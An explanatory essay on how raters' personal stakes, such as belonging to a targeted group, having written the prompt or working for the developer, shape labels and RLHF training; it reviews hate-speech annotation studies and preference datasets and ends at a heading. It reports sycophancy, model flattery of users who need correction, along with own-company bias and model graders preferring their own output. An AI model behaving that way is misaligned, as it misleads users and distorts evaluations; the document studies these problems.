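# How evaluators' personal stake in outputs shapes what models are trained to say

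## How ratings train a model, and what a stake in them is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. During post-training, its developer relies heavily on people's judgments to turn that predictor into something that answers questions. A person records whether a piece of text is insulting, accurate, or better than another piece, and training adjusts the model to fit those records. People who make these judgments are called raters (research papers also call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers).

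A rater has a personal stake in a text when it is connected to their own life. It may mock a group they belong to, give advice about their own marriage, or assess the company that pays them. Many raters have no such stake. If a stake biases the ratings, a model trained on them can repeat that bias in its answers to many people who know nothing about the raters.

### Where judgments enter

Judgments reach a model by four routes, and the simplest uses labels. Raters mark a large set of comments as toxic or not, and a developer trains a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to reproduce their marks. The classifier then sorts text that no rater has seen. Dolma, a published recipe for assembling pretraining text, includes a classifier trained this way on a set of labelled comments called Jigsaw. Developers can remove text it flags before a language model trains on it. Guardrails,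 models that screen users' prompts and a chatbot's answers, do a similar job after release.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters and three guardrails on sentences from the web. Two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, though the researchers had deliberately weighted that sample toward sentences on which the systems disagreed. In a larger pool of sentences, each flagged by at least one filter, Meta's guardrail Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of those that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. A plain list of sexual words, which was not trained on ratings, also flagged more of the sentences about transgender people (76.8% against 48.5%), so a skewed output does not by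 itself show that the raters were skewed.

A chatbot gets its tone and manner largely from preference pairs. Each pair is two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one the rater preferred. The developer uses many pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then uses the scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

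Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers hand much of the judging to a model grader, a language model that often works from written rules. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. The rules can be specific to a single prompt. In one example, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The grader checks that there are exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and then, more loosely, that the language stimulates curiosity. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but low in bias, while those of a model grader are consistent but biased. The claim that human judgments are low in bias may not hold when the raters have a stake in the outputs.

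In the remaining route, a developer writes a document describing how its model should behave and trains the model to follow it. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude itself uses the text to make training data for future versions of Claude, including rankings of possible responses. The people who write such a document probably have more influence than any single rater, and they answer to the company that sells the model.

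### One answer's way through RLHF

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his sister's wedding for a work trip and that she has stopped answering his calls. He asks whether she is overreacting. The model has been through instruction tuning, which is training on questions paired with good answers, so it replies to him, whereas a model trained only to predict text might have continued his story. It produces two replies. One says that missing a wedding is seriously hurtful and that he should apologise before he explains. The other says that his career matters too and that she will forgive him in time.

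A rater sees the replies side by side and marks a preference, perhaps on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". If the rater picks the reassuring one, that choice goes into the data as a preference pair, often reduced to a win and a loss without the rater's reasons. "Chosen" means better than the other reply on the screen, though both may be bad, and Lambert stresses that it does not mean correct.

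Next the developer trains the reward model, which is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model altered to output a single number. Training adjusts it until chosen replies tend to score higher than rejected ones (a later section works through the formula). The reward model can then score answers to questions no rater saw, such as a question from a woman who has fallen out with her business partner. If raters tended to favour reassurance in quarrels, a reassuring answer to her will probably score well.

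In the last step, the chatbot answers a batch of new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the chatbot's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the word fragments in high-scoring answers become more likely, and the cycle repeats. Tendencies shared by thousands of choices affect the chatbot considerably, while one rater's choice about one wedding has almost no effect. One well-known result of such tendencies is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users who need correction or doubt. Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases to watch for in preference data, and mentions as an open research question whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the replies.

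### Forms of stake

The man with the angry sister is the prompt author. If the chatbot asks him which reply he prefers, he is rating advice about his own conduct. An outside rater neither wrote the prompt nor appears in it.

A rater can also belong to the target group, the group that a text describes or attacks. A Muslim rater deciding whether a comment about mosques is hateful has this kind of stake, whoever wrote the comment. Employment and ownership create another kind. An OpenAI employee rating an answer that compares ChatGPT with its rivals has a reason to prefer answers that favour ChatGPT, and so does the firm that writes the rating instructions. An own-company bias is a shift in a model's answers in favour of its maker.

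When the grader is a model, it may be grading its own output. If it has to choose between its own essay and another model's, it may pick its own more often than the quality warrants. Researchers call this self-preference. The term describes a pattern in the scores and doesn't imply that the model cares which essay wins.

### Knowledge and interest

A personal stake can improve a rater's judgment. For example, antisemitic writers online put triple parentheses around the names of Jews, and a Jewish rater is more likely than most to recognise the punctuation as an insult.

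A personal stake can also distort a rating. The man who missed the wedding would like to hear that he did nothing wrong, so a reply that tells him this will look better to him. Yet he also knows things that no outside rater does, such as whether he could have moved the trip and what his sister said on the phone. The subject is hard because people with a stake in the answer often also have knowledge needed to judge it.

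*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) tries to separate reviewers' expertise from their bias, using almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where working scientists sit on the committees and often judge proposals close to their own research. In Li's model, a proposal has a true quality Q that nobody observes, and the committee wants to fund it only if its expected quality exceeds some bar U. A reviewer from the same field gets a more precise signal of Q, but also a private benefit B if the proposal wins, and so recommends it whenever its expected quality, given the signal, exceeds U − B.

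Expertise and bias affect a reviewer's ratings differently. Expertise helps the reviewer tell strong proposals from weak ones, so the strong ones get higher ratings and the weak ones get lower ratings. Bias raises the ratings of all proposals regardless of quality, or lowers them all if the reviewer sees the applicants as competitors.

Li measured quality by later publications and citations, which did not come from the reviewers. These existed even for many rejected proposals, since applicants for these large grants had often nearly finished the work before they applied. Each additional permanent committee member who had recently cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent (holding the total number of such reviewers fixed), about the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But those reviewers were also better at spotting good work,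 and treating applicants they had cited like strangers would have lowered the quality of the funded research by two to three percent. These figures come from a draft. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

Raters of chatbot answers rarely have anything like a citation count to check their judgments against. They can check factual answers against the facts, but they can't look up five years later whether a comment really was offensive. Suppose 70% of raters from the group a comment targets call it toxic, and 40% of other raters do. The group's members may recognise a slur that the others miss, or they may object to a fair criticism because it is a criticism of them. The other raters may also have reasons to be lenient, since people outside a group can still have an interest in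 what others are allowed to say about it. The 30-point gap is not enough to tell which of these explanations applies.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reach a similar conclusion about labels in general in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, which draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They trace bad labels to error, ambiguity, impossible tasks, subjectivity and the identity of the rater. These causes can look alike in the finished data but need different fixes. Agreement among raters doesn't show that their labels are correct, because they can all misread the concept in the same way.

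### One right answer, or several

How to interpret a gap between groups depends partly on whether the question has one right answer. The long-standing practice in machine learning assumes that it does. Developers collect several labels for each item, take the majority or the mean, and treat any departure from it as noise. They have good reasons to do this. Some raters click at random to get paid sooner, others misunderstand the instructions, and a rater who labels a tree as a strawberry (an example from Harvey and colleagues) is not offering a perspective. A filter must also either allow or block each comment, even when raters disagree. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, Gautam and Srinath (2024) draw on the psychology of cognitive bias, which they treat as a deviation from rational judgment that passes from raters into labels and then into models. But they also call raters' lived experience irreplaceable,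 and they warn that raters may mistake harmless banter for hate speech when they don't know how the people who wrote it normally talk.

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) describes perspectivism as the view that differing labels on subjective questions are legitimate readings from different social positions, and that a model should capture the spread of readings across a population. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which considers several perspectives only during labelling, from a strong form, which carries them through to the model's output. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces a shift from treating disagreement as noise to trying to predict it.

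Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that people confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater whose label is far from the group's mean is biased in the statistical sense, but she isn't necessarily prejudiced. If she belongs to the affected community and knows the context, the mean may be what reflects prejudice, and a majority vote discards the best-informed label in the set.

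*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), itself a perspectivist paper, concedes that anyone who keeps every label must still work out which differences are valid and which are mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues add that researchers seldom state the limits of acceptable disagreement. A painting of a bird might be labelled "bird" or "painting" but not "cat", while the line is much harder to draw for hate speech. Developers can settle part of the dispute by deciding what they want from raters. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, so their disagreement is the finding. In prescriptive labelling, they apply a written definition, so disagreement suggests that the definition is unclear or was misapplied.

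Neither position handles raters' personal interest well, though. If every departure from the mean is error, the one rater who recognises a coded insult counts for no more than a careless one. Accepting every reading as legitimate means accepting that of the man who wants his sister to be in the wrong. He sincerely prefers the flattering reply, but that is a poor reason to train a model to flatter the next person. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that developers choose openly, task by task, between a democratic procedure that weighs everyone equally and an expert-driven one that counts lived experience as expertise. This is sensible advice about how to weigh raters' knowledge, but it leaves open how to discount the same experts' personal interest.

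### What the studies can show

Much of the evidence on target groups comes from comparing existing groups of raters. Such comparisons can show that members of a group label differently from other people, by how much, and on which texts, but not that membership is the cause, because the groups also differ in politics, habits and much else. In earlier work on hate speech that Fleisig and colleagues cite, race helped predict disagreement while gender and education did not, and social media use and opinions about online toxicity helped a great deal. To determine which group is right, researchers also need a standard independent of both.

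An experiment gives better evidence about causes because the researcher decides who has the stake. If the researcher gives a random half of the participants a reason to care about the answer, a reliable difference between the halves must come from what the researcher did to them. Researchers can assign some stakes this way, such as by having a stranger spend ten minutes writing an argument, but they cannot assign others, such as being a migrant.

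Munir and colleagues had 104 people each rate the harm of ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality on a five-point scale. They recruited half the participants because they had direct experience of the topic and half because they lacked it. In one arm, a chatbot also interviewed participants about their relation to the topic before they rated the posts. The two recruited groups did not differ detectably in their harm ratings (p = .61), but the average rating was 3.12 with the interview and 2.78 without it.

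The lack of a difference between the recruited groups is weak evidence that experience is irrelevant. With 52 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it screened for only one kind of experience per topic. The researchers also acknowledge that the interview may have had an effect because people who had just talked about their identity guessed what the researchers were looking for and rated accordingly. But they report that interviewed raters agreed with one another less, which is not quite what one would expect if they were all trying to please.

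In a training experiment, researchers alter the ratings, train a model on them and check whether its answers change. This can show that a leaning passes from data into a model, but not that the data at any particular company lean that way. An audit examines a released model's answers on a subject such as its own maker. It can measure a slant, but usually several explanations remain possible, as with the list of sexual words. Company documents are evidence of what a developer wanted, though Lambert calls the effort developers put into making models follow those documents a major unknown. A public incident proves that something can happen, and sometimes its cause is known, but it gives very little idea of how often it happens.

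## Raters who belong to the group a text is about

Several studies that compare raters inside and outside a target group use the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, paid American crowdworkers to judge about 40,000 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. Each worker said whether a post was hate speech, rated it on scales such as insult and dehumanisation, and marked which groups it targeted. The workers also reported their own race, religion, gender, sexuality, age and politics, so researchers can pick out, for example, the labels that Jewish raters gave to posts about Jews.

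### Comparing labels on the same posts

In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) tested whether people see more hate in posts about their own group. They used 135,556 of these labels, from 8,472 raters, and paired each label from a group member with each label a non-member gave the same post. The table shows 100 invented pairs for posts about Muslims.

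| Muslim rater's label | Other rater: not hate | Other rater: unsure | Other rater: hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hate | 39 | 2 | 6 |
| Unsure | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Hate | 15 | 3 | 28 |

The two raters agree in 70 pairs (the diagonal). The Muslim rater gives the more hateful label in 21 pairs and the less hateful one in 9. Giorgi and colleagues summarize such a table with two numbers. Bias prevalence is the share of pairs in which the raters disagree, here 30/100 = 0.30. Bias intensity measures how lopsided the disagreements are, here (21 − 9)/30 = 0.40. It runs from −1, when the group's members give the less hateful label in every disagreement, to +1, when they always give the more hateful one. The product of the two numbers is the net difference, 12 pairs in 100, so even an intensity near 1 matters little if the groups rarely disagree. Neither number depends on a correct answer, so "bias" here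 means only that the two groups differ, and one could equally say that the non-Muslim raters have a bias intensity of −0.40.

Sixteen of 29 groups labelled posts about themselves differently from everyone else by more than chance would explain. Ten labelled more hate and six labelled less. Most intensities, which measure the net difference as a share of disagreements, lay between −0.25 and 0.25. Within that range, if raters disagreed in 30 pairs out of 100, the net difference would be at most 7 or 8 pairs. Giorgi and colleagues call this a mild tendency to see more hate in attacks on one's own group and stress that it is not universal.

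The largest gaps involved transgender raters, who disagreed with other raters in more than 40% of pairs about transgender people. Gaps were also large for Mormons and the oldest raters. But transgender people made up less than 1% of the raters, and only 60 raters were Mormon. Across posts about all targets, transgender women and gay raters labelled more hate than other raters, while transgender men and lesbian raters labelled less.

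The pairing method gives disproportionate weight to posts with many raters, a weakness that probably matters most for small groups. A post with four raters, one of them from the target group, yields three pairs, while a post with 100 raters, ten of them from the group, yields 900. Most posts in the corpus have only a few raters, but those in a small reference set have more than 50 each and may dominate the results.

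Small groups are hard to recruit, so a developer might want a language model to play their members. Giorgi and colleagues tried this with the model Solar. For every label in the corpus, they told Solar the human rater's race, religion, politics and so on, and asked it to judge the same post as that person. They compared labels for 1,950 combinations of a rater group and a target group. The human raters showed a reliable difference in 900 combinations, and Solar's personas in only 65. In the 36 combinations where both did, the human and persona intensities were almost unrelated (r = −0.105). An exception to this poor match was that men and the personas of men both labelled more hate toward gay people than other raters did.

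Solar and the three other models tested were small, with under 11 billion parameters, and a stronger model might imitate people better. Without personas, larger models don't clearly agree with any one group more than others. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three models with human raters on four labelling tasks. The models' estimated chance of agreeing with a rater ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across demographic groups, and the group they agreed with most changed from one dataset to the next.

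### General strictness and sensitivity to one's own group

A rater who readily labels posts as hateful will also do so when the posts are about her own group. This is a problem for the comparisons above, because older raters in the corpus labelled more hate against most targets and younger raters labelled less. If older raters flag more attacks on old people, they may just be stricter overall.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate the two. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that examiners use to estimate the difficulty of a task and the strictness of a marker at the same time. Sachdeva and colleagues used a version called the many-facet Rasch model. It predicts whether a rater will give a comment rating k on some question (say, "strongly agree" that it is insulting) or the rating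 one step below:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability of rating k, and θ is the hatefulness of the comment. The difficulty of the question, δ, is high for a question about genocide, because few comments go that far. The rater's severity is α, and τ_k allows some steps on the scale to be harder than others. The name "severity" is confusing, because a rater with a high α has lower odds of giving the more hateful rating.

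The researchers then took the 4,276 Black or white raters who had judged both comments about Black people and comments about white people, and estimated α separately for each kind of comment. They call the white-target severity minus the Black-target severity the rater's lean. General strictness raises or lowers both estimates, so it cancels out. The median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. The typical Black rater's odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent ratings were therefore 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people, while the typical white rater's were 0.97 times as high. If the typical Black rater was equally likely to choose either of two adjacent ratings for a comment about white people, they would choose the higher one about 59% of the time for an otherwise equivalent comment about Black people.

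The researchers also fitted a model with a separate term for every combination of rater race and target race. Raters in most groups were more sensitive to comments about their own group. This effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters but not for Latinx raters, although the corpus includes many of them. When the researchers tested raters one at a time, most showed no significant lean, though about 17 labelled posts per person is very little data for such a test.

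Their paper also shows that a yes-or-no label can hide differences between how women and men judge a comment. One comment claimed that women don't need to be funny. Both women and men tended not to class it as hate speech, but the women rated it as more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than the men did.

Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" and argue that white raters should, where needed, learn to match minority raters' sensitivity, partly because developers could then stop recruiting minorities to read abuse about their own groups. This may be a good policy, but the model can't show that the minority raters are right. It estimates a comment's hatefulness from the same pool of raters, about three quarters of whom were white, so "controlling for hatefulness" means comparing each group with the pool's consensus. White raters also reacted more strongly to comments about white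 people, so the effect is not confined to groups with long experience of abuse.

In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) tested whether the link between a comment's meaning and its hate score differed by the rater's race. They used comments about people of colour from the corpus, represented as lists of numbers that capture word meanings. The link did differ across 44,813 records, but the difference explained only about 1.9% of the variation left unexplained by the rest of the model. Explicit attack words were more strongly linked to higher scores among white raters, while material that depends on context, including insults in Spanish, was more strongly linked to them among raters of colour. The researchers suggest that familiarity with a culture or language might explain some of this.

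That would be useful evidence that insiders know more, but the outcome measure is a problem. The hate score in the corpus comes from the Rasch model, which estimates a score for each comment after adjusting for the severity of its raters. Two raters who disagreed about a comment would therefore seem to be assigned the same score for it. If so, the analysis mostly reflects which comments white and non-white raters happened to receive, rather than how they judged them. Splitting raters into white and non-white is also crude, since it treats a Korean American as an insider to comments about Mexicans. The word clusters changed considerably when the researchers used different word representations, and they recommend treating the clusters as exploratory.

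### Beliefs that go with identity

Raters outside the target group are not neutral by default. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people but contained no slurs ("I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"). Black raters found these posts a little more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale), but the two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

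Raters' beliefs mattered much more than their race. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57). The gap between Black and white raters on offensiveness (0.30 standard deviations) is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.15, even assuming groups of equal size. Raters who thought hate speech was harmful gave higher ratings, and those who valued the freedom to offend gave lower ones.

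Part of the link between raters' racist beliefs and their leniency toward anti-Black posts is close to circular. A person who denies on a questionnaire that racism is a problem will probably also deny that a given post is racist, and raters answered the questionnaire after rating the posts. But raters with racist beliefs were also more likely than others to rate posts in African American English as toxic, even when the posts attacked nobody. So a gap between Black and white raters may come as much from white raters' hostility as from Black raters' personal stake. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, matched the ratings of people with racist beliefs better than those of other people on the anti-Black posts.

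The relationship between raters' politics and their labels can change with the material. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a dataset of social media posts about US elections, Republicans applied the hate speech label more often than other raters did. In Sap and colleagues' study, conservatives saw less racism. Posts about an election attack parties as well as races, so some may have targeted Republicans, but the published comparison doesn't match raters with the groups the posts targeted.

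### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Most of this research concerns social media posts. For chatbots, the best-known ratings by demographic group are in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For the more balanced of its two parts, the researchers recruited 123 Americans across a range of ages and races. Each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 questions about problems such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation. The researchers discarded 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. Because all the raters judged the same conversations, differences between groups can't come from who received which conversation, as they can in the Berkeley corpus.

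Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than raters of other races did. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits matter more than others for perceptions of safety, and that raters in a diverse pool disagree a lot. Homan, one of the DICES researchers, later led a study that found differences between raters with different combinations of traits, particularly race and gender.

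The researchers also had in-house safety experts label each conversation. The experts disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of the conversations. They called 30% unsafe that the crowd called safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. These experts oversee safety evaluations and write the raters' guidelines, so they had a professional stake in the question, but it evidently didn't make them lenient toward the chatbot. They may have been stricter than the crowd because they knew the rules better.

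DICES, however, is weak evidence about how raters judge text about their own group. About 22% of the conversations touched on race and 10% on gender, but Aroyo and colleagues did not compare how, for instance, Black raters and other raters judged conversations about Black people. The overall averages combine such conversations with others, such as those about medical advice, in which a Black rater has no obvious group stake.

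### How little membership predicts

Several careful studies find that raters' group membership hardly helps predict their labels, although it should if membership affects how they label. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten datasets of subjective labels for qualities such as toxicity, irony and politeness. Facts about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in the labels, and the top figure came from a dataset that also recorded attitudes and habits. By comparison, similar facts explained about 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

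In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, with a separate output layer to learn each rater's habits. They then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, but these brought no significant improvement. When they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes, the shared layers worked just as well. For large language models, *Beyond Demographics* (2025) similarly found no significant gain from training on raters' demographics, but a fairly large one from training on each person's own labels.

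The most recent challenge is statistical. Some raters are stricter than others, and an analysis that ignores this can make a whole group look strict when only a few of its members are. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) gave each rater their own baseline and used a method that pushes small or uncertain effects toward zero. In both the Berkeley corpus and a second dataset, POPQUORN, no effect of a rater trait by itself remained. Most of the remaining effects came from the wording of the texts, and a few came from combinations of rater traits and wording. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

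These results are compatible with the differences that Sachdeva and colleagues found. In the earlier example, 70% of the target group and 40% of other raters call a comment toxic. If one rater in ten belongs to the group, membership accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the labels despite the large gap of 30 points, because three in ten members don't call the comment toxic and four in ten non-members do. If only one comment in ten concerns the group, and membership makes no difference to how the other nine are rated, the average gap shrinks to 3 points and membership accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation.

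*Beyond Consensus* warns labelling researchers against inferring a person's judgment from their group's average, an error called the ecological fallacy. The choice of raters still matters, even when group membership is a poor predictor of individual judgments. If three members of the group judge the comment above and the majority decides, it is labelled toxic 78% of the time, compared with 35% for three raters from outside the group. Majority voting widens the gap between the groups from 30 points to 43. Researchers have trained classifiers on different groups' labels to see which differences carry over to the models.

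The studies with negative results also provide little evidence about how raters judge texts about their own groups. Hu and Collier's regression has no term for whether a rater belongs to the group a text targets. Maurer and colleagues measured features of the language, such as the number of slurs or named groups, but didn't directly test for such a match. Orlikowski and colleagues used general toxicity data, and they write that they would expect group information to help more when texts concern the raters' own groups. They mention earlier work in which LGBTQ raters, for example, tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters did. The negative results are good evidence against treating a rater's race or gender as a summary of their opinions, but much weaker evidence against an effect on the small share of texts that are about the rater's own group.

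### Knowledge, interest and who signs up

People close to a text sometimes understand it better than outsiders. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes a cyberbullying study in which both the people who wrote the posts and third parties labelled them. The third parties were less likely to pick up implicit references to bullying.

In principle, the pattern across posts could help separate this knowledge from interest, as it did in Li's study of grant committees. Raters with better knowledge should rate coded insults higher but friendly uses of a reclaimed slur lower, whereas raters with an interest should rate nearly everything higher. Sachdeva and colleagues' group term measures a uniform shift, which looks more like interest. But knowledge would produce the same shift if the comments contained many coded insults and few friendly slurs.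 Distinguishing the two would require sorting the comments by what they mean without relying on either group of raters. This is hardest for posts with no slurs or open threats, like those Munir and colleagues wrote for their experiment on recalling lived experience, because people disagree about what such posts mean.

Neither explanation easily fits the six groups that found less hate in text about themselves. Their raters may have recognised banter or grown used to abuse, or many of them may not identify much with the group.

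In the Berkeley corpus, raters decided which groups a comment targeted, so even the choice of posts depends on them. They agreed only moderately (0.60 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). A rater who reads a vague remark as an attack on Black people is likely to tick "Black" as the target and also to rate the remark as hateful, so the two judgments are not independent.

Raters choose whether to take the job, so those from a targeted group may not be typical of it. American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labeled the corpus, and nearly half of them were atheists or had no religion. Muslims were the corpus's most common religious target, but only 56 of the raters were Muslim. The typical task took 49 minutes and paid about $7. Someone worn down by insults to their religion has little reason to read more of them for that pay, while someone who wants such insults removed might gladly take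 the job. The 56 who signed up could be thicker-skinned than other Muslims or more determined to report abuse, and their labels can't show which.

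## Raters who wrote the prompt and raters who did not

People often write their own views into their questions. Someone who asks a chatbot why we use only 10% of our brains presumably believes that we do, and if she then chooses between two replies, she does so with that belief in mind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that RLHF makes models more sycophantic when prompt authors rate the replies than when outside raters do.

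### The conjecture

A rater might prefer a reply that endorses a false belief because agreement seems kinder, even if she knows the belief is false. She might also share the belief and think the reply is correct. Shapira and colleagues call this second reason self-agreement. A person who states a misconception in a prompt usually holds it, whereas an outside rater is only about as likely to hold it as anyone else. So if self-agreement explains much of raters' preference for agreement, prompt authors' ratings should favor agreement more than outside raters' do, and so should the reward models and chatbots that developers train on prompt authors' ratings.

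Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people believe the myth about the brain. Raters who believe it choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 30% of the time, out of kindness or carelessness. When prompt authors do the rating, the agreeing reply wins 80% of comparisons, because they all believe the myth. With outside raters, it wins 45% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3), and a reward model would learn to favour the correction slightly. But if 90% of people believed the myth, outside raters would still choose the agreeing reply 75% of the time, so changing the rater does little about errors that nearly everybody makes.

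The conjecture also assumes that prompt authors believe the opinions they write and don't change their minds when they read a good correction. Neither is certain, because a worker paid to write prompts may make up the opinions in them, and many people ask a question because they suspect they are wrong.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. Their theorems, covered in a later section, concern how a preference for agreement passes from ratings into a model. Their experiments used public reward models and did not compare prompt authors' ratings with other raters'.

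### Three datasets of preferences

The closest evidence comes from a Meta paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply in three public datasets. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to identify users' claims, judge whether each was valid, and rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing. They then calculated a margin by subtracting the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable reply from the percentage in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

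What the margins imply for the conjecture depends on who wrote the prompts. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected, the raters wrote them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how American crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. These workers were judging replies to their own requests, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as choosing as if they had written the requests.

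The workers wrote these messages as part of a paid job, though, so one who asked for advice about a quarrel may not have had one. In about 27% of the comparisons Anthropic collected, workers were asked to provoke the model into harmful replies and choose the more harmful one, so their messages need not reflect anything they believed. (Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention only the helpfulness task, so their sample may leave this part out.) The dataset also reflects the tastes of rather few people, since at one stage about 20 workers had produced some 80% of it.

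Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can try language models for free. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts this as a strength, because voters cannot judge a model by its reputation. Hiding the names also makes it harder for employees to vote for their own company's model, but it does not remove a visitor's interest in her own question. Visitors are unpaid, so their questions probably come from their own lives more often than the HH-RLHF workers' questions do, although some visitors surely type in riddles to test the models.

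Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built Meta's Community Alignment dataset by hiring 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour, to choose among four replies from a model. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the raters wrote the rest and every later prompt. The researchers had found that ordinary sampling from a model tends to produce replies with similar values, so they told a model to write several replies at once that represented diverse values.

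| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the opening prompt | the rater | the rater | the rater or the researchers |
| Raters | American crowdworkers | visitors to a website | paid raters in five countries |
| Replies to choose from | two | two | four |
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
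| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, invalid claims in moral or interpersonal conversations | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall margins depend partly on how often the replies differed. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The difference between the first two datasets also depends on the grader. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the grading, the margin was larger in Chatbot Arena (10.2) than in HH-RLHF (7.1). All three graders found a positive margin in every dataset, and the smallest was always in Community Alignment. But the graders often disagreed about which of two replies was more agreeable (κ between 0.29 and 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

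### A weak preference for agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the general preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. On valid factual claims, where the person making the claim ought to prefer a reply that confirms it, the margin for agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

The researchers also counted replies that endorsed a claim, or let it pass, when they should have challenged it. Preferred replies had this fault more often than the alternatives, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They had the opposite fault, challenging a user who is right, less often, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Chatbot Arena's visitors therefore avoided unwarranted challenges about twice as strongly as they favoured unwarranted agreement. This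 may well be because prompt authors who know their subject can tell when a reply wrongly contradicts them.

These results are evidence against the simple explanation that RLHF teaches models to flatter because raters like being agreed with. They don't rule out preference data as a cause. The researchers point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and a model can still learn that agreeing with users raises its ratings. They did not test this by training a model on these ratings, but they did train one on ratings from a model grader that used written rubrics (the section on how a leaning passes into a model describes the result).

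Three of the nine researchers also helped build Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best, so they have a personal stake in the comparison. This is no reason to dismiss it, since the researchers analyzed the datasets in the same way and reported results from several graders.

### Invalid claims about right and wrong

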